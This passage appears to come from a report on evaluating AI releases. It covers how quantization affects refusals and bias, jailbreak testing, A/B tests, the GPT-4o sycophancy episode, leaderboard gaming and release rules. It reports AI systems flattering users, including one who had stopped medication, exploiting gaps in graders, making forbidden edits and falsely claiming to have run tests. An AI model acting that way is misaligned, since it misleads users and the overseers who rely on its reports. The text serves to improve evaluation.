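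Gains and losses nearly cancel out even though there are usually more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the model's confidence. When a model is wrong, its first choice is usually only slightly ahead of its second, so a small disturbance can swap them. In one 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers on a general knowledge test changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. On a question with four options, a wrong answer that changes has at least a one in three chance of becoming right by luck.

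Dutta and colleagues describe flips as a warning that may or may not show up as visible damage. They accept that accuracy may be enough if a company uses a model for work that closely resembles the benchmark. But they did find some damage in longer answers. On a test of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of 10, Llama 2 70B scored 7.4 and its six compressed copies scored between 6.8 and 7.2. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the 4-bit copy often ignored instructions. When asked for books published after 1980, for example, it included some from 1954. The researchers call their reading of the answers subjective, and they picked their ten published examples from about thirty questions with similar problems.

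A later study, *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026), calculated how much two models with the same score can differ in which questions they get right. If both have an accuracy of *a*, the share of questions that both answer correctly can be anywhere from 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to *a*. At 70% accuracy, the range is 40% to 70%, so one model could be right and the other wrong on up to 60% of questions. The study's measurements are harder to use because even the 8-bit copies scored 10 to 17 points above or below their originals on a science test, which probably means that the test conditions were not the same.

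Compression can also flip answers between socially biased and unbiased. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) reports that Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses flipped this way, while overall bias scores changed by less than 2%.

Rath and Maliakkal themselves studied pruning, a different kind of compression that sets some weights to zero. They tested models on questions that don't give enough information to answer, so the right response is "unknown". After they pruned half the weights of Mistral 7B with a method called Wanda, a standard measure of its error in predicting ordinary text rose by only 3.5%. But the pruned model gave the stereotyped answer 52% of the time, up from 28%. It would have passed a routine quality check even though it guessed much more often. In two other models, the same pruning hardly changed the rate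 of stereotyped answers but raised the error measure by 28% and 47%.

### Stable quality and fewer refusals

The clearest test of whether quality scores can substitute for safety tests comes from *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026). The paper examined 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models from four families in llama.cpp formats, AWQ and GPTQ. Six combinations were baselines, and the other 45 were compressed copies.

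Each copy answered about 735 prompts that tested quality, including summaries, questions and programming tasks, and about 468 that tested safety. The safety prompts tested whether the copy refused harmful requests, resisted attempts to trick it, and avoided common falsehoods and bias. Kadadekar called a copy a *hidden danger* if its quality score fell by no more than 2 percentage points, or rose, while its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. A company that checked only quality would probably approve such a copy.

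Nine copies met this rule, and a tenth narrowly missed it because its quality had fallen by 2.1 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. These are three of them:

| Copy | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The quality score here is BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer. The smallest Llama gained 8.5 points after rounding. Rounding is unlikely to have improved the model that much, so the gain is probably a reason to distrust the score.

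The other two hidden dangers were copies at 2 and 3 bits. None of the 22 copies in Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M or Q4_K_M met the rule, and their refusal rates changed by less than 3 points, as scored by an AI judge. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after further checks. The lowest format he would consider is Q5_K_M, and he would test even that before using it.

He also compared each quality measure with each safety measure, which gave 36 pairs. In every pair, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Each correlation is weak evidence because he tested only a few copies of each model. Still, a company could use quality to predict safety across models only if the relationship were consistent, and he did not find one that was.

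The study has one independent author. Its largest models have about 7 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that companies run in data centres. The prompts were single messages in English. Both judges were AI models. The second, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 items and changed none of the ten cases, but the two may miss the same errors.

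Refusals were also hard to measure. Kadadekar counted them with both text patterns and an AI judge, and for one copy the two methods differed by 65 points. By the judge's count, no Q3_K_S copy's refusal rate changed by as much as 10 points, so the one hidden danger in that format depends on how the study counted refusals. The AWQ and GPTQ copies also ran in different software from the llama.cpp copies, which could explain part of the difference between formats. I trust the losses of 50 or 60 points more than the cases near the threshold.

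### Rounding errors compared with random ones

In November 2026, Kaya tested whether 4-bit rounding has a particular effect on refusal or whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. He ran two kinds of test on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In the first, he supplied the opening words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. In the second, he gave the model jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past its refusals, and let it begin its own reply.

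Two of the three models changed, in opposite directions. With an obliging start, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of replies, up from 18.0%. Kaya's own blind labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 points, though the 95% confidence interval was very wide (6 to 33 points). On the jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied 34.8% of the time, down from 45.0%. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The third model, Qwen3-4B, did not change significantly on either test.

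Kaya then made artificial copies of the two models that had changed. He calculated the rounding error in every weight and either shuffled the errors within each group or replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. Across six such copies of each model, behaviour changed by an average of 0.4 points for one model and −1.1 for the other, both consistent with zero. The real rounding errors had changed it by 6.2 and −10.3 points. When he reversed the sign of every error, the estimated effects also reversed, though neither was significant by itself. Larger errors of the same pattern had larger effects. The direction of the change therefore depended on the specific errors, not just their size.

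Quality checks that measure text prediction can miss changes in how a model responds to harmful requests. In one of these artificial copies, with half the real rounding error, Llama's ability to predict the original model's text was almost unchanged, but its compliance rate with jailbreak prompts was already 5.8 points lower. Conversely, MXFP4, another 4-bit format, did the most damage to Qwen2.5-3B's predictions but did not significantly change how often the model continued a harmful reply.

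These results support Kadadekar's practical conclusion that a compressed copy should be tested for safety even if its quality is good, but they weaken the broader idea that 4-bit copies generally refuse less. Kaya's standard 4-bit copies changed by less than 3 points when given plain harmful requests with no supplied opening, while Kadadekar's worst cases lost 12 to 68 points.

Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B with AWQ and GPTQ, with different results. In Kadadekar's study, both copies refused over 20 points less often. In Kaya's, the AWQ copy showed no clear change on jailbreak prompts, and the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often. The studies used different prompts and software, so neither result refutes the other. Both found little change in refusals with Q4_K_M.

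Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had already found that the best quantization method depends on the model. Of three 4-bit methods, one called QUIK kept Llama 3.1 8B as safe as the original, with 93% safe answers on their set of difficult questions. On Mistral 7B, QUIK was the worst of the three, lowering the share of safe answers from 85% to 76%.

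Kaya's study is limited because he was the only human labeller, his main AI judge was itself a 4-bit model, and he tested only small models. Staying within limits involves more than refusing harmful requests, but neither Kaya nor Kadadekar measured whether a compressed assistant checks its work or asks when it is unsure.

### Accepting a compressed copy

A company should first give the original and the copy the same prompts under the same settings and compare their answers one by one. The total number of changes is hard to interpret without a baseline, which the company can get by comparing the original with itself or with an 8-bit copy. Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly shifting the overall rate. When he ran an unmodified model twice with ordinary random sampling, the verdict differed on 15% to 19% of prompts.

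The direction of the changes is more informative. For Qwen2.5-3B, the verdict changed on 101 prompts. If the changes had been random, about 50 would have gone each way, give or take 10, but 68 went towards harmful content and 33 away from it. The 60 gains and 60 losses in the earlier example show no such imbalance, but someone should still read a sample of them, because 60 new spelling mistakes offset by 60 corrected ones would not matter much, while 60 new breaches of instructions would.

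Safety tests should run alongside the quality tests, as Kadadekar recommends, so that a copy with a good quality score still has to pass them. They should include harmless requests that look harmful, because a copy that refuses everything would otherwise pass. A company that sells an assistant as careful should also test it with questions whose answers can't be found and tasks with a forbidden step, and compare the logs of both versions. Before seeing the results, the company should decide how large a decline it will tolerate. Kadadekar's 10-point limit is a research threshold and would be far too lenient for a product that handles dangerous requests.

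The company has to run these tests on the exact file it will serve, in the same software and with the same prompt format. A label such as "4-bit" does not describe a copy well enough. At 5 bits per weight, one of Kaya's copies of Qwen2.5-3B produced more harmful content, but a llama.cpp copy of the same size did not. In 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, his MXFP4 copy of that model failed to stop and went on to write an invented message from the user. In an agent, such a message might grant a permission that nobody gave. If the company records a digital fingerprint of the approved file, it can easily check later that nobody has replaced it. It should repeat the tests after any new conversion or change of software.

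The company should also measure whether the compressed copy is smaller or faster. Rath and Maliakkal found that their pruned models took up as much storage as the originals and ran no faster on Apple hardware, so users would have had a more biased model with no benefit.

If a 4-bit copy fails, the obvious alternative is an 8-bit copy, if there is enough memory. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies changed a rate significantly after correction for multiple tests, and the four Q8_0 copies in Kadadekar's study changed refusals by at most 2.6 points. For a model with 7 billion weights, an 8-bit copy takes about 7.4 gigabytes, compared with 3.9 for a 4-bit copy. On a phone without that much space, the realistic alternatives are another 4-bit format or a smaller model, and a tested 4-bit copy may well be better than either. A company that tries several formats until one passes should test that one again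 on new prompts.

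## Testing candidates on users: votes, ratings and return visits

Stored tests can't show how people will behave with a new assistant, so before a full release a company usually runs an A/B test on a small share of its users. On public leaderboards, volunteers vote for the better of two answers. Both methods catch mistakes that experts miss, but they depend on what users notice and what somebody records.

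### What an A/B test measures

Suppose a company runs an A/B test in which it randomly assigns 10,000 programmers to assistant A and another 10,000 to assistant B for two weeks. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike. In the second week, 62% of the first group and 60% of the second use their assistant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points, so the company can conclude that A brought more people back.

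The test doesn't show why users came back. They may have liked that A was fast, or that it never interrupted them with a question. If A edited a file it should have left alone, the program may not fail until a month later, after the test has ended. Even a longer test would miss the damage if the programmer never connected the failure with A.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) draws on thousands of such tests at Microsoft and recommends regularly giving both groups the same version to check the testing system. At the usual 95% confidence level, a statistically significant difference should then appear about 5% of the time. A much higher rate means something is wrong with how users are assigned to groups or how the data are recorded.

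Usage records can mislead even when users are properly assigned to the versions being tested. In one Microsoft test, engineers added code that slightly slowed the step after a click on a search result, and the number of recorded clicks went up. Websites fail to record some clicks because the browser moves to the next page before the record reaches the server. The delay probably gave more records time to arrive, without anyone clicking more often.

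Delays tend to put users off. Kohavi and colleagues cite research at Amazon, Google and Microsoft in which delays of a few hundred milliseconds dramatically harmed revenue and user experience. Unlike a slow web page, an AI assistant may use the extra time to catch an error. But users notice the wait immediately and may never learn about the error, so short tests of user behaviour probably favour the faster candidate.

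### Worse search results and higher revenue

A fault in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the fault looked like a large improvement by these measures.

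Kohavi and colleagues explain that people who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more advertisements, which looked better next to bad results. Over time, these users would move to a competitor, but a short test would end before many of them had left.

To find a better measure, the researchers split the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

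A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. If worse results raise the queries per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22, a gain of 10%. If the user then gets frustrated and has only 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6.

The first part of the formula, the number of users, is no use in an A/B test because the company decides how many people are in each group. The third part, queries per session, is ambiguous because more queries may mean that people are struggling, while fewer may mean that they have given up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion, assuming that satisfied people return more often.

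Bing also stopped judging changes by revenue alone. In a later test (Bing, 2013), extra links inside advertisements raised revenue but worsened measures of user engagement, probably because the links took up space on the page. The team kept the links but showed fewer advertisements per query on average. This version still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, with no measurable harm to users.

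### Why companies trust users over experts

A company that ignored its users' behaviour would have to rely on its staff's opinions, which are often wrong. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. They also cite figures showing that about 10% of Google's roughly 12,000 experiments in 2009 led to business changes, and that Netflix considered 90% of what it tried to be wrong.

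Good ideas can also go unnoticed. A Harvard Business Review article quoted by GoodUI says that in 2012 an employee suggested a new way of displaying headlines in Bing's advertisements. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tried it in a simple A/B test. Within hours, revenue was so high that it triggered an alert for results that seem too good to be true. The faulty search results had also raised revenue, so revenue alone was not enough to tell a good idea from a bug.

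These failure rates show that experts are bad at predicting how a change will affect a metric, but not whether the metric is a good measure of the product. A Bing engineer who predicted that worse search results would harm the product would have been right, even though revenue didn't fall in the test.

Users know better than testers do whether they want a short answer, a gentler tone or a recipe without nuts. They also bring problems that nobody at the company has thought of, in languages that its staff may not speak. When users can judge the result for themselves, as with a document title or a font, a preference test measures its quality almost directly. They are much less able to judge a legal argument or a diagnosis, and often ask for one because they lack that expertise.

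### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI favoured users' behaviour over its testers' judgement when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The company's own account of the update gives the stages of review but leaves out most of what happened internally. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds many details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

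Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told the newspaper that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues asked him why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. A handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety went into A/B tests. Users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees whom the newspaper does not name.

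HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. An unnamed member said the team found that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI confirms the outline, including its decision to launch despite the testers' unease, but its account is hard to reconcile with the employees' on sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The employees describe a discussion devoted to sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but the public evidence doesn't show whether that was the case.

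OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. A version could therefore do very well on the intelligence and safety tests that narrowed the candidates to a handful, while telling users whatever they wanted to hear.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Complaints began right away. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more worrying reports, including one from a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the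 truth so clearly.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, 28 April. On Tuesday, Altman wrote that all free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would probably get it later that day, Fortune reported.

OpenAI restored GG, the version it had released in late March. Altman had already written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI kept GG because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding, though they don't attribute this to a particular source. Hundreds of millions of people a day therefore went back to a version that was still too sycophantic, though less so than the one it replaced.

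An A/B test was unlikely to reveal GG's fault at that point, because it measures only the difference between two versions. HH was presumably tested against GG, the version most people then had, so any flattery they shared would not have affected the result. If a company compares each update only with the last one, its model can change a great deal over many updates without any single test looking bad.

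HH won by being agreeable. Its win shows that ratings and return visits can favour a less careful system, since a careful assistant would have questioned the café idea and the decision to stop taking medication. The case is not evidence that users' ratings favour speed, because neither account suggests that HH answered faster than the other candidates.

### Harm that users enjoy

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In its longer account, it attributed the problem to a combination of changes, including the additional reward for thumbs-up ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

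Users' preferences had influenced GPT-4o before that. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes training the model on the responses people chose when ChatGPT showed them two side by side. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did well with users but improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. The account is third-hand, from people involved in the training, but it fits what happened in April.

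The public complaints don't prove that the A/B test's measurements were wrong. They came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and the average user may have kept enjoying HH until it disappeared. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model that outside experts judged safer. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October, according to four employees, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with people. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

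Bing's remedy would not have helped with HH, because sessions per user measures return visits, and HH was ahead on those. It is reasonable to assume that people return to a search engine because they found what they needed. They may return to a chatbot for the same reason, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that return visits show it is useful. But they may also return because the chatbot flatters them or because they have become dependent on it.

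OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied heavy use before the April update. They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may turn to ChatGPT more often, so the finding doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. It is still a good reason to find out who is using ChatGPT more, and how they are doing, before counting the extra use as a benefit.

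Serious harm may also be too rare for a small test to detect. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. In a group of 10,000, that is about 7 people. If a candidate raised the rate by half, its group would have 10 or 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the company would need roughly 112,000 people in each group. It would also have to check their conversations for these signs, which OpenAI wasn't doing at the time. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the same increase would mean about 280,000 more people showing these signs.

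Several additions would help an A/B test detect such harm. Reviewers could read a random sample of conversations from each group without knowing which version produced them. The company could ask some users a month later whether the advice had turned out well. It could also leave a small group on a much older version, which would expose gradual drift. Reading conversations raises privacy concerns, and a month is a long wait for a company that updates its models every few weeks. OpenAI has since promised that concerns about behaviour can block a launch even when its A/B tests look good.

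### From votes to ratings

Users' preferences also decide public rankings. Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, has compared language models since 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies advertise their positions and that a clear lead can influence which version they release.

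Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sport. It gives each model a rating *R* and chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes. On the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

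Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead gives it 91%. The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly if a chain of other comparisons connects them. It assumes that if model A beats model B, and B beats model C, then A would also beat C.

The models at the top of the ranking are now very close together. The table shows five of the top ten text models in mid-October 2026, from IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. The fourth column gives the results of the formula above.

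| Model | Rating | Votes | Expected wins against the leader | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1525 ± 9 | 4,892 | – | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 8 | 6,272 | 47% | $20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1504 ± 3 | 79,415 | 47% | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1501 ± 6 | 13,063 | 47% | $50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1497 ± 5 | 31,437 | 46% | $3.75 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's line of faster, cheaper models. Based on its rating, voters would prefer it to the leader in 46% of comparisons, and it costs less than a fifth as much as Claude Opus 5.5. For casual conversation it could easily be the best choice in the table. But visitors vote soon after the answers appear, and few are likely to check every fact first, so the ratings can't show whether a small gap in votes hides a large gap in accuracy.

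Close rankings are also fragile. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes work at MIT and IBM in which removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so random mistakes would rarely have as large an effect. The new leader was another version of GPT-4, and a buyer would have lost little by picking either.

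Other errors affect many votes in the same direction. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two that Arena found in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary conversations that it had turned into comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model. A preference for flattery would be much harder to remove this way, because it is part of what the voters like.

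### Private variants and Llama 4

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under false names. Singh and colleagues collected a sample of comparisons from January to March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta in March alone, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models. Google had ten during the whole period, and academic laboratories had none. A company could test many variants and publish only the best score.

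The researchers were mostly from Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. As an experiment, they entered the same model on the leaderboard twice under different names. The two entries were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error for the identical models overlapped. With margins of about ±21 points, two copies of one model should differ by around 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But the result still supports the researchers' point, because a company that entered 27 identical copies and published only the highest rating would gain about 22 points from luck. In October 2026, only 31 points separated the first model from the tenth.

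The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that these sizes depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Arena estimated that a company that ran 50 tests with 3,000 votes would gain around 11 points, and that the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. Luck alone would produce a gain of about 11 points if each rating had a margin of ±10, so Arena's figure is plausible for the part of the gain that comes from luck.

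Collecting new votes removes only the effect of luck on a variant's rating. A variant that wins by flattering people will keep its high rating, just as HH would probably have won a second A/B test. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. That is fair as long as the model voters prefer is also the best one for the people who will use it.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that anyone could test as many variants as its system had room for, that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. Singh and colleagues had already answered part of this. They say Cohere had never tested a private variant before their experiment, and being allowed to run private tests doesn't help a laboratory much if it doesn't know it can.

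Companies can also train models on data from these comparisons. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the effect on human votes.

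Meta went further than private testing with Llama 4. The model it entered on the leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, wasn't the one it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to optimise for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and added the released version, which did significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. Developers who chose Llama 4 for its ranking would have received a different model from the one voters had rated.

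### Arena's rules in late 2026

Arena tightened its rules after these disputes, but it still allows the practice that Singh and colleagues criticised. They had asked Arena to limit the number of private variants a company can test, for example to three at once, and to publish every score permanently. The version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* in force in autumn 2026 allows a company to test several private variants, receive the results in confidence and withdraw a variant at any time.

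Arena now marks the score of any model that it tested in secret as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. It originally planned to do this only for companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are needed. Once Arena has begun to test a public model, the model's developer can't stop the process or suppress the result.

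The rules also cover cases like Llama 4. If a company wants a rating for a model that people can't yet use outside Arena, it has to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model within two weeks. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs. The April edition, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let a company choose the system prompt for its public model. The current text no longer includes that permission, which matters because a prompt can make the same model warmer or more talkative.

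Outsiders can't easily check how strictly Arena applies these rules, and it has a financial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses, at a rate of more than $30 million a year. It names OpenAI, Google and xAI among those it works with. This doesn't show that it favours them, and its published data and ranking software allow some independent checks.

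### Counting what agents do

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents by what happens during real tasks, such as whether the user downloads the finished file, complains or asks the agent to try again. Two of these measures at first gave an advantage to agents that made more mistakes.

One of Arena's measures was whether an agent corrected an error straight after the user pointed it out. Suppose one agent makes 20 errors and corrects 18, while another makes 2 and corrects 1. The first would score 90% and the second 50%, even though the second made far fewer errors. On 30 September, Arena changed the measure to cover every turn it could judge, so that getting something right the first time also counts.

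The other measured how quickly an agent recovered after a command failed. An agent whose commands never failed got no credit, and any successful command after a failure counted as a recovery, even if it was unrelated to the problem. Since 12 October, Arena has instead measured failures per command, using a language model to identify failures. The change shifted many agents' scores.

On 8 October, Arena introduced a ranking called the Alignment Index, which covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task. A satisfied user may never notice these. A company could count them in the logs of its own A/B tests and compare the counts with return visits before deciding which candidate won.

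## Approving or stopping a release

After the A/B test, the company has a table of each candidate's results. Someone has to decide whether to release a candidate, send one back for more work or keep the current version. Reasonable people can choose differently from the same table because they apply different decision rules.

### Three rules for one table

Suppose reviewers read the logs of assistants A and B on the 200 programming tasks from the opening example, and expert testers spend a week with each.

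| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 82% | 78% |
| Typical time | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Tasks with a forbidden edit | 3% | 0.5% |
| Tasks with a false claim to have run tests | 6% | 2% |
| Testers' impression | Capable, but declares success too early | Reliable, but asks too often |

The company could combine the figures in a weighted sum. It might start with the percentage of tasks passed, then subtract 2 points for each minute, 2 for each percentage point of forbidden edits and 1 for each percentage point of false claims. A would score 82 − 8 − 6 − 6 = 62 and B would score 78 − 14 − 1 − 2 = 61, so A would rank higher.

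With these weights, each minute saved offsets one more percentage point of forbidden edits, so a version of A that took two minutes and made forbidden edits on 5% of tasks would still score 62. The result depends on the weights, which are hard to justify. If the company subtracted 3 points for forbidden edits instead of 2, B would win by 60.5 to 59.

Alternatively, the company could set minimum standards and compare speed only among the candidates that meet them. If it allows forbidden edits on at most 1% of tasks and false claims on at most 5%, A fails both standards and the company chooses B. If it raises those limits to 4% and 7%, both candidates qualify and the company chooses A because it is faster.

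Under the third rule, expert testers can veto a candidate whatever its figures are. They might reject A for declaring success too early but allow B despite its questions. But a veto only removes candidates, so the company still needs another rule to choose among the rest. If the testers reject both, users keep the current version.

A weighted sum works well when the company can express everything in one unit. For example, the break-even rule for extra care weighs the cost of failures against the cost of waiting, both in dollars. A small difference between candidates changes a weighted sum only slightly, whereas a limit of 1% accepts a candidate at 0.9% and rejects one at 1.1%. But a weighted sum gives zero weight to anything nobody measured.

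Minimum standards suit limits set by the user. A programmer who told the assistant to leave a file alone did not agree to have it edited in order to save three minutes, and the time saved may go to other users. The main danger is that a strict standard can keep a worse product in use. If the current version makes forbidden edits on 5% of tasks and A is the only candidate, rejecting A leaves users with more forbidden edits than A would make. The company should also compare each candidate with the version that people already have.

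The choice of rule can matter a lot for fast, cheap models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was nearly level with Claude Opus 5.5 on Arena. The startup Gray Swan tested how often models exploit gaps in a grader to get a high score without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Gemini 3.8 Flash did this 62.8% of the time and Opus 5.5 did it 4.1%. Gray Swan deliberately looks for this behaviour, so the rates on ordinary jobs are probably much lower. Still, a company that wants an agent to work unsupervised could reasonably set a minimum standard that rules out Flash, while one that wants a chatbot for casual questions might not need that standard.

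### Showing that a faster candidate is not worse

A company often wants to release a faster candidate if it is about as good as the current version. A common mistake is to run a small test, find no statistically significant difference and conclude that the two are equal. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared three models for the meeting summaries in Cisco's Webex product. With 114 meetings, none of the differences in accuracy was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the smallest corrected p-value was 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is therefore poor evidence that the models were equally accurate. The models did differ significantly in how much of each meeting their summaries retained, and gpt-5.1 retained the most.

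A better method is a *non-inferiority test*. Before the test, the company chooses a margin, the largest drop in quality it would accept. It approves the faster candidate only if the confidence interval rules out a larger drop. If both candidates succeed on a share *p* of tasks and the margin is δ, the number of tasks each candidate needs is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

With the first number, 1.645, a candidate whose success rate is lower by exactly the margin has at most a 5% chance of approval. With the second, a candidate that is truly as good has an 80% chance of approval, which is called the test's *power*. For a success rate of 80% and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.32 / 0.0004, or about 4,900 tasks per candidate.

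| Largest acceptable drop | Tasks per candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 19,800 |
| 2 points | 4,900 |
| 3 points | 2,200 |
| 5 points | 790 |

Many companies will have only a few hundred test tasks. With 500 tasks per candidate, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Even if the candidates got identical scores, the test could not rule out a drop of 4 points. If approval required ruling out a drop of more than 2 points, an equally good candidate would have only about a 20% chance of passing.

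Giving both candidates the same tasks can greatly reduce the number needed, because a hard task then affects both scores. The number depends on *d*, the share of tasks that one candidate passes and the other fails. If the overall success rates are equal, the company needs about 6.18 × *d*/δ² tasks. With *d* at 10% and a margin of 2 points, that is about 1,550 tasks, each attempted by both candidates. The reduction disappears if the candidates' failures are unrelated, because *d* is then 32% and the formula gives 4,900 again. Running the same 500 tasks ten times doesn't replace running 5,000 different tasks, because repetition averages out the model's randomness but not the luck in which tasks the company chose.

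Real conversations are one source of shared tasks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking past conversations, removing identifying details and asking different models to continue from the same point. For agents, another language model imitates the tools' responses. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in these responses can reveal to the model being tested that the situation is artificial.

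The company can use the break-even rule to set the margin. In the earlier example, where each failure cost $20, the margin would be 1.4 points. Choosing the margin after seeing the results would defeat its purpose, since the company could pick one that the candidate meets.

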